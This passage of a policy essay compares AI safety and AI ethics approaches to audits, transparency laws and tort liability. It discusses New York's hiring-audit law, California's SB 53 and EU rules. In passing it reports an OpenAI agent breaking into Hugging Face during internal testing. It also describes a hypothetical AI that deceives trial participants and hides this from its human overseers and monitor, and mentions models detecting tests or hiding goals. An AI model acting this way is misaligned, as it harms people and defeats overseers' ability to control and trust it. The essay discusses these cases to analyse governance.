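This number needs some care. Roytburg and Miller label each paper by counting safety keywords and ethics keywords, and label each author by combining the scores of their papers. By that method, 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network are mixed. But the calculation seems to have no place for them. The paper says that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links are to other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links are to other ethics researchers. Suppose there are 100 links between the camps. Then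 there must be about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, and

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The figures match only if every author counted belongs to one camp or the other. So Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors, who matter most to a study of cooperation, or assigned each of them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller's method also produces some of the separation they find. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both people's labels, which pushes them into the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compare their result with networks in which they shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling removes this effect, so the comparison doesn't correct for it.

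They also claim that cooperation depends on very few people. Their abstract attributes over 85 per cent of the connections between the camps to 5 per cent of papers, but the table behind this claim is about authors. It shows that 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps run through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When the camp labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. A few prolific people connect this network however its members are labelled, so the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics.

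A better sign of separation is how many pairs of researchers are connected through a chain of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. Separation between the camps doesn't fully explain this gap, because ethics researchers are also poorly connected to each other, with only 15.0 per cent of pairs linked within five steps.

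Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured what papers discuss, while Roytburg and Miller measured who wrote them, so combining the two studies into a single measure of the divide would be a mistake. If two alignment researchers wrote a paper about responsible AI, it would count as bridging in the first study and as a link within a camp in the second. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could also write a paper together that never mentions their disagreement. Neither study counts joint campaigns or legal proposals, so neither tests the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas propose.

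### Cooperation in practice

Military AI is the clearest case of cooperation on policy. According to Stix and Maas, activists, lawyers and institutions from both camps, including the Future of Life Institute, had by 2021 worked for years on regulating it. People can campaign together against weapons that select their own targets even if some fear the weapons may soon kill the wrong people and others fear giving machines power that humans may later regret.

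Roytburg and Miller give two less convincing examples of cooperation. They cite broad support for the 2023 letter calling for a pause, although that letter set off much of the public quarrel. They also note that people in both camps have founded new laboratories because they were dissatisfied with the industry, but founding separate laboratories shows a shared complaint more than cooperation.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body, tries to bring AI safety and AI ethics together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see it as a sign that the two fields have begun to connect. Roytburg and Miller, who addressed their study to its members, also welcome it, but note that its call for papers still tends to sort safety and ethics into separate tracks. This arrangement looks more like the two fields coexisting separately than integrating.

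Roytburg and Miller want the association to run joint tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. The benchmarks seem more promising than compulsory co-authorship, because a model that passes one half of a test and fails the other gives researchers from both fields a specific result to argue over, while co-authors can divide a paper between them and never discuss their disagreements.

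### Häggström's second thoughts

In 2024, Häggström wanted AI ethicists and AI safety researchers to join forces against the accelerationists. In his summer 2026 essay, *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, he still thinks the camps have a great deal in common, since both criticise the leading companies and want far-reaching regulation. But after more thought he finds an alliance much less realistic, because one camp thinks AI is dangerous because it is too stupid, and the other because it is becoming too smart.

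He cares about this difference because he wants the alliance to build public pressure. He believes that governments must stop the race towards superintelligence as soon as possible and will act only under such pressure, so the public has to understand how capable AI is becoming. He thinks critics who call language models "glorified autocomplete" make that harder and unintentionally help the companies. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. He complains that the critics played down its competence, even though that competence made it dangerous.

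Some critics have nearly the opposite complaint, that AI companies benefit from directing attention to existential risk. Bristow and colleagues list whether they do among the questions that divide people. Someone who thinks they do will see Häggström's warnings as free publicity for the companies. Since each side can accuse the other of helping the companies, a shared dislike of them won't settle the disagreement.

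Häggström's objection applies most strongly to the broad political coalition, which needs a shared public message. It applies much less to the proposal from Stix and Maas, who designed their agreements for people who cannot resolve this sort of dispute. For example, Dignum could support a law restricting what AI agents may access, because she thinks companies give them too many permissions. Häggström could support it too, though he would want much more. But the campaign he has in mind would require her to warn people that AI may take control, and she has called headlines about that irresponsible.

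## Audits and transparency rules that serve both agendas

Stix and Maas wanted the two camps to agree on specific measures, and audits look like a good place to start. An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by someone able to report failures. Responsible-AI scholars want audits to catch discrimination and show who should answer for it. Alignment researchers want outsiders to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. It would be useful if one audit could do both.

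Two American laws show how bias audits differ from evaluations for catastrophic risk. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly bias audit of software that helps them decide whom to hire or promote. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, which in practice means evaluating what their models can do.

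| | Bias audit (Local Law 144) | Capability evaluation (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is examined | An employer's hiring tool | A developer's most powerful models |
| What triggers it | Using the tool to screen people | Training above the compute threshold |
| When | Within a year before use, then yearly | By the time of release, and during internal use |
| Access needed | Applicants' sex, race and results | The model itself, ideally with its safeguards off |
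| After a bad result | The employer publishes it | The developer follows its own published framework |

The biggest practical difference between bias audits and capability evaluations is the access they require. An auditor can do the New York calculation on a spreadsheet of past applicants without opening the software, but a capability evaluator has to work with the model. A bias auditor also compares rates, so one odd rejection proves very little, whereas if a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent once in a thousand attempts, that single success is an important result that an average would hide. Evaluators also have to worry that the model may detect that it is being tested.

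A combined audit would therefore consist of two separate audits. Still, the two laws share a weakness, because neither sets a pass mark. Local Law 144 lets New York employers keep using a tool with terrible results, though other discrimination laws still apply. Under SB 53, the developer defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so a company can get into trouble for breaking its promises but can avoid this by promising less.

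### How New York's hiring audits turned out

The main number in a New York audit is the impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule.

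Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

Nobody outside the companies can know whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they do this, so two companies with identical software can decide differently. A company with no audit on its website may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have done the audit without publishing it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance"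 because researchers can count only the employers that comply.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The penalty is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with bad ratios would help the plaintiffs.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Of these audits, 53 per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. In the smaller set from the student study, 96 per cent of the ratios were above 0.8, which sounds like a contradiction. But an audit covers each sex, each racial group and each combination, so it can easily contain twenty ratios. If each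 had an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be

1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 56%

So the two figures are consistent, and a low ratio somewhere in an audit may mean little. In one example from the city's rule, 7 of 17 Native American women were selected, for a ratio of 0.789. Interviewing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

Missing data can hide real discrimination too. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several this was true of far more applicants than not. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are unidentified, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

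s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower figure is calculated by assuming that everyone unidentified belonged to the group and was rejected. If another 50 people had applied for the job in the earlier example without giving their sex, and all of them were women, the ratio for women could be as low as 0.53 or as high as 1.2, with the men's rate unchanged. Under the assumption behind the lower figure, which the researchers admit is extreme, 70 per cent of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If they instead assume that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, that share falls to 28 per cent.

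Some audits contained no information about real applicants. The city allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough historical data, and 16 per cent of the reports did so. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number function. Those scores were unrelated to race or sex, so audits done this way couldn't have found bias if it was there.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed it up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential ones. Enforcement relies on complaints, yet 75 per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department.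 The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The law was the first of its kind and the city barely enforced it, as its defenders can fairly point out. But better enforcement would not fix the law's scope, because an inspector who finds no audit must still determine how much weight a manager gives a score. It also would not make the published audits useful to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the student study, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

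### Why deployers need something from developers

Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues point out that usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. New York City can regulate employers within its borders but not a software company somewhere else, so its law puts the audit duty on the employer, which knows less about the tool than the vendor does.

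The EU AI Act comes closer to serving both agendas. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build products on those models.

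Deployers have separate duties under the Act for high-risk uses such as hiring. They will have to monitor how the system works, tell workers about it, and assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies and some companies will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system. Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch support these assessments and are developing tools for them. They want the tools to make clear the limits of any method for comparing risks.

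Although the procedures are separate, the definitions overlap. The Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk, alongside harm to public health and safety. A regulator could therefore ask the developer of a very large model about both discrimination and loss of control in the same investigation.

American states have mostly kept the two agendas apart. Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions since January 2026, and it prohibits discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). That prohibition adds the consequence missing from New York City's law. SB 53, by contrast, applies to developers and addresses catastrophic risk, which MultiState (2025) summarises as an incident that injures 50 or more people or does $1 billion in damage. This definition would not normally cover a hiring tool that unfairly rejects a million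 people.

New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also imposes safety and reporting duties on frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million. It takes effect in January 2027, according to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services. From then on, an employer in New York City and the developer of the model inside its hiring software may both have legal duties, under laws written for different purposes.

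An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the provisions that legislators dropped to satisfy opponents. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. A state department will instead make yearly recommendations to the legislature. SB 53 is now mainly a transparency law. The legislators seem to have known its limits, since the findings in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) state that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

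### Which disclosures both camps can use

Transparency rules can serve both groups more easily than tests can, because ethics and safety researchers can read the same document for different reasons. Model documentation is the best example. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics researchers study where training data came from to hold someone accountable for it, including when it contains copyrighted or abusive material. Safety researchers study the same data to learn what a model has memorised and how well it copes with new situations. Ethics researchers have developed standard data sheets and "model cards", which describe a model's intended uses and performance, and safety researchers have developed safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A developer could put most of this information in one file.

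*Published safety frameworks* help alignment researchers more, at least in California. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) lists what a large developer's framework must describe, including its use of outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally, such as the risk that a model might get around the company's oversight. But the framework must also cover internal governance, and responsible-AI scholars can use that part to ask who was supposed to prevent a failure.

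Companies may redact parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published on Public.Law, they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then compare what the company knew with what it published. New York's law has no such protection, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old results were lost unless a researcher had saved a copy.

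*Incident reports* could serve both camps, depending on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. One category of incident is loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would not fit that category unless someone had been hurt. Alignment researchers would still want a report, because an escape that does little damage is the best kind to learn from. The European Act's broader definition of a serious incident includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it is more useful to responsible-AI scholars.

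California's authorities may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The public will instead get yearly summaries of anonymised, combined data starting in January 2027, according to ZwillGen. These summaries are good enough for someone studying how often models misbehave, but they don't help someone who wants to hold a particular company accountable.

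*Whistleblower protection* is probably the least controversial of the four. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law protects some employees of frontier developers. People in both camps have relied on insiders, and some ethics researchers lost their jobs for speaking up. But because the law covers only frontier developers, it doesn't protect a recruiter who notices that her company's software rejects older applicants.

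### Where the two designs conflict

Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can tell whether a model crosses one before anyone has tested it, but they are a poor measure of harm. The health program that underestimated the severity of Black patients' illnesses almost certainly needed a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. This is a problem for alignment researchers too, because a law for the largest general models would probably miss specialised tools such as the drug-discovery system that came up with thousands of possible chemical weapons. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such systems would also bring in thousands of harmless ones.

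A law triggered by use can cover small systems, but it may apply too late. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no deployer to audit. SB 53's framework covers internal use, but the law's transparency reports are due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially changed model.

Testing before release can miss discrimination that depends on decisions the developer never sees. Employers, for example, choose how high a score an applicant needs. A tool might treat two groups alike at the median but very differently among the top 5 per cent, where a popular employer makes its choices. Even New York's audits miss this, because they always use the median as the cutoff, even if the employer uses a different one. The sensible answer is to require an audit from the developer when a model passes a compute threshold, and from the deployer when the tool is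 put to use. The developer should also have to pass on the information the deployer's auditor needs.

Independence is a problem in both kinds of audit. New York's rule disqualifies auditors who helped to build or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either, but it lets the employer choose and pay the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that reported whether tools had "passed" various standards, even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. A reader learns little from a pass, because the auditor may have been lenient or employers with failing tools may have kept the results to themselves.

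California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report misconduct by them. It is modest and useful to both camps. SB 813, as introduced the same year, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. This could make matters worse, because that defence would give developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by choosing the auditor itself and paying it from a fee on the whole industry.

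Frontier laboratories could also let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to unreleased models and to the staff who run them. This would help with the timing problem, because the evaluators would be there during training and internal use. It would also help with tracing, because they could ask who had approved a risky test and what that person knew. But evaluators who depend on the laboratory for access may hesitate to report findings that embarrass it. For the arrangement to count as an audit, the evaluators would need a right to report to a regulator without the company's permission, and the company would have to be unable to remove them for doing so.

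### What each camp has backed

People in both camps have asked for stronger rules than they got. In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, the bill that California's governor had vetoed the year before. Cohen and his co-authors wanted developers to report to governments, but they also wanted some agents banned, and disclosure rules would not meet that demand.

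On the other side, Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, found the New York audits inadequate and proposed better ones. They want employers to submit audits to a public register in a standard format, keep old versions available, and check for bias against more groups. Loi and colleagues want guardrails for an uncertain future as well as rules for present harms, and could therefore support frontier transparency. But they object to letting superintelligence dominate the debate, so they would presumably resist a law that covered only catastrophic risk.

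AI safety and AI ethics researchers have been slow to work together on audits and transparency rules. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at papers that engage constructively with the other field and found that 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, compared with 1 of the 21 from AI ethics. Ethics researchers discussed oversight more often in confrontational papers (7 of 26). The numbers are small, a language model coded the papers without an independent check, and no theme differed significantly between the fields overall.

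If the pattern is real, it is a waste. Ethics researchers have spent three years finding out how companies can get around an audit law. Companies can decide that the law doesn't apply to them, test on invented data or overwrite old results. A frontier developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could try much the same things.

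## Liability and its limits for catastrophic harm

A developer that gets around an audit can still be sued. Tort law, which lets people seek compensation from those who injure them, covers AI without any new statute. It compensates victims, and a lawsuit can also reveal who decided what, which matters to responsible-AI scholars, although a settlement may keep that information private. Alignment researchers mostly like the incentive it gives developers. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that frontier developers impose risks on everyone else without paying for them, and that they would be more careful if the law made them pay.

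### What a claimant must prove

In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused her injury. The second is the hardest to prove. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a longer article by Weil, she must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and American law doesn't count declining to build the system as one. This is a problem for anyone who thinks uncontrollable agents shouldn't be run at all, because a developer could follow every established safety practice, lose control of such an agent, and still not be negligent.

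Under strict liability, a claimant must show that the defendant's activity caused her injury and that the rule covers that activity, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger. If it bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation even if he took reasonable precautions. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and stay highly risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil wants courts or legislatures to extend it to advanced AI systems that are hard to predict or control.

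Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence over strict liability. He argues that once several companies offer models with the same dangerous ability, a court will struggle to call releasing one uncommon. He also objects that strict liability ignores benefits to other people. A model that finds software flaws may help defenders more than attackers, but its developer would pay for the attacks and receive nothing for the defence. Weil would reward those benefits with subsidies. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability would make companies insure against injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers, and that customers would pay for both through higher prices.

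Weil's best argument is that developers who must pay for all the harm they cause have a reason to try to invent better precautions. Negligence law requires them only to follow established practices, and alignment researchers lack good ones.

As a compromise, Ramakrishnan suggests letting a claimant take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a person. An agent that breaks into another company's servers would seem to meet that test. The rule would also help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for access.

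### Who pays under current law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant will have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anybody was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so an applicant whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects will have to rely on another law. Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence. The developer of an agent that hid its goal in every known test would probably try this defence.

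A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence claims about AI under national law. The European Commission withdrew it, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision. The EU has therefore strengthened its rules for defective products without making fault-based claims easier to prove.

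In the United States, most of the law on AI injuries will come from judges. Ramakrishnan lists several early suits against chatbot developers over users' suicides. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, a teenager's family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release its model before a competitor's. The family would have to prove this, but the allegation shows the kind of conduct a negligence suit can make public. A claimant might also want to argue carelessness even when she doesn't have to, because juries tend to award more against a defendant that behaved badly.

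OpenAI both trains ChatGPT and runs it for the public, so a case like that doesn't require a court to divide responsibility between developer and deployer. Cases about hiring software often do, because one company supplies the software and another uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected applicant could proceed against the supplier on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in 2025, would let people sue developers over defective AI products. It would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. For now, contracts settle much of how liability is divided. According to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, American software companies still disclaim all liability in the terms that customers must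 accept. Third parties injured by the software, however, have not agreed to those terms.

California's legislators have moved away from liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, focused on liability for harm, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. The cap applies to the state's penalties for violating the act, not to damages an injured person might win. Schwarcz and Wolff approve of the change because they think regulators need incident data more than larger penalties.

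### Why a firm discounts harm it cannot pay for

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it caused but can collect only what the company has. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects the care that people and firms take. Let *x* be what a firm spends on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *L* the harm, and *A* the firm's assets. Society would like the firm to minimise

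x + p(x) · L

but under strict liability, a firm that considers only its own costs minimises

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

Suppose a $0.5 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected harm would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, so society would save $1 billion by spending $0.5 billion. But a firm with $10 billion in assets can lose at most $10 billion. Its expected loss would fall only from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion, so it won't spend $0.5 billion on the precaution. It would need $50 billion in assets to break even.

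Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing after an accident if the court counts it as reasonable care, so the firm saves the whole $0.2 billion. That still isn't enough for this firm, but a firm with $25 billion would now take the precaution. Shavell therefore finds the problem milder under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis, finds it worse under negligence in a model where care costs money, although negligence still works better for a single yes-or-no precaution like this one. The advantage also depends on the court knowing which precaution the firm should have taken.

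How many AI developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers a $20 billion liability, which is a fifth of the harm in the example and roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. He concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it and that the smaller start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors gave them more money. Both are much larger now than when he wrote, but a company's valuation is a poor guide to what it could pay after a catastrophe, because investors would mark it down as soon as they learned that its model was the cause.

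Ramakrishnan describes a worse possibility, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a developer has already caused more harm than it can pay for, but the case will take years to resolve. A second disaster would cost it almost nothing extra, while a huge commercial success might save it, so its best financial move may be to speed up.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller harm that reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The system was plainly misaligned, and the people who deployed it had no good reason to expect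 its failure to be so limited.

If the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost is $2 billion. Weil would then give each participant $20 million in punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, so that the developer and deployer pay the $2 billion before a catastrophe that could leave them unable to pay.

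The award is 200 times the compensation. Weil admits that American courts resist such high multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) calls the idea unprecedented, warns that it may violate the constitutional right to due process, and doubts that companies would respond much to an indirect and noisy signal.

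The award would be a noisy signal because the jury has to estimate a tiny probability. If it picks 0.1 per cent instead of 0.2, the award halves. Weil replies that every policy against AI risk rests on a similar estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate more reliable.

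A more serious problem is that near misses may be rare. The $2 billion award covers the whole risk only if a deployment like this one is certain to produce a smaller harm that reaches court. If that happens one time in ten, the developer can expect to pay only $0.2 billion for a $2 billion risk. Courts could multiply the award by ten, but a $20 billion award would make many developers judgment-proof again.

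Developers might also learn to prevent small harms without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the best precautions against the small harm would also have reduced that risk. He concedes that this works badly if developers don't expect warning shots, and an agent planning a treacherous turn would give none. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face did not wait to act, and his proposal would be most useful in cases like that.

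### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that scales with how dangerous their models' capabilities are. A developer couldn't deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough capital. The insurer may be more cautious than the developer, and the developer starts paying for the risk before anyone is hurt. Insurance doesn't replace liability, because companies have little reason to buy cover for damages they would never owe. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) suggested that insurance could work alone, but comments published by the Institute for Law & AI object that it probably won't work without liability.

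Shavell showed in 1986 that compulsory insurance can make firms less careful. If an insurer can see what precautions a firm takes, it charges careful firms less. If it can't, the firm pays the same premium whatever it does and no longer has its own assets at stake, so it has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance. The table applies this to the firm with $10 billion in assets and the $0.5 billion precaution, assuming that premiums equal expected payouts.

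| Arrangement | Saving from the precaution | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $0.1 billion | No |
| Strict liability, $20 billion of cover, visible precaution | $0.3 billion | No |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of cover, visible precaution | $1 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of cover, hidden precaution | nothing | No |

Insurance works only if it covers the full loss and precautions are visible, and Trout's figures suggest that no commercial insurer would sell such cover. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude the relevant disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

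Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could observe the precautions AI developers take, because cyber insurers have spent two decades trying to reward good security with little success. Cyber insurers mostly rely on questionnaires that miss how a company has set up its defences, and an insurer that is stricter than its competitors risks losing customers to them. So most premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry. Insurers also lack good evidence about which defences work, partly because the lawyers they send in after an attack sometimes don't want the details on record. Ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers would have less data about AI and would know even less about which safeguards to demand.

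Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a narrow requirement could avoid some of this. He wants a few large developers to buy catastrophe-only cover from a single specialist insurer, preferably one they own together. With no rival to undercut its prices, the insurer could afford to inspect the developers properly.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) takes nuclear power as its model and proposes that developers alone should be strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a limit, and should have to insure against them. Deployers would owe victims nothing for such accidents. Weil rejects the limit because the public would bear any losses above it. He says that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so developers should carry the risk of the worst outcomes. He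 is right about the incentive this would give developers, but a developer without the money will not bear those losses whether or not the law sets a limit.

### What liability can do before an extinction

After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, and neither developers nor governments could pay damages. Liability can therefore reduce this risk only by changing what developers do beforehand, while they still expect courts to function. Punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance work this way, and so does the fear of prison, which Shavell mentions as a way to influence people who have too little money for the threat of damages to deter them.

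Fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their systems are. A developer that investigates whether its model might escape creates evidence that a claimant could use, as an employer does when it publishes an unfavorable audit. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society depends on the same few companies to discover the risks. He suggests legislatures could increase damages against a developer that failed to investigate or hired no independent evaluators, and make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe, but he doubts these measures would be enough.

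*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gave tort law a supporting role, and Weil replied that it should be central. Later that year, Ramakrishnan moved towards Weil's position in the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing for building on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature while highly dangerous capabilities had yet to appear. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were appearing, and he now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent parties checking their work before anyone is harmed.

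## Which disagreements are about facts and which about values

Ramakrishnan changed his mind about liability because dangerous capabilities seemed to be arriving. He had to revise a forecast, but not his values. Many arguments between responsible-AI scholars and alignment researchers might end the same way, but others are about values and would continue even if both sides accepted the same probabilities.

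If two sides would stop disagreeing once they accepted the same facts and forecasts, their dispute is factual, in a broad sense that includes forecasts and claims about causes. If they would still disagree, they may want different things, which makes the dispute evaluative, or they may be using a word differently, which makes it conceptual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) give a clear example of an evaluative dispute, between two Lex Fridman podcast guests' views on AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda argued that talking to an AI system can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman didn't contest the reductions but thought human company was better, so the two would have disagreed even if their forecasts had been identical.

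The test has to include probabilities for the effects of policies as well as for the dangers. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent may still have a factual disagreement about a moratorium, because only one expects companies to ignore it.

The probabilities being compared also have to be of the same event. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) writes that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the main danger is the power a superintelligence would give people, such as a doomsday cult that wants a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. An alignment researcher and someone else could both put the risk from a rogue system at one in 100,000 and the risk from a cult at one in a hundred. If the researcher's estimate covered both risks and the other person's covered only the rogue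 system, they would seem to disagree sharply even though they agreed about each.

### The four claims under the test

Each of the critics' four claims contains more than one kind of dispute.

| Claim | Factual | Evaluative | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People choose whether and how to build AI | Can governments restrain companies that are racing each other? | Who may decide what companies build? | What counts as having a choice? |
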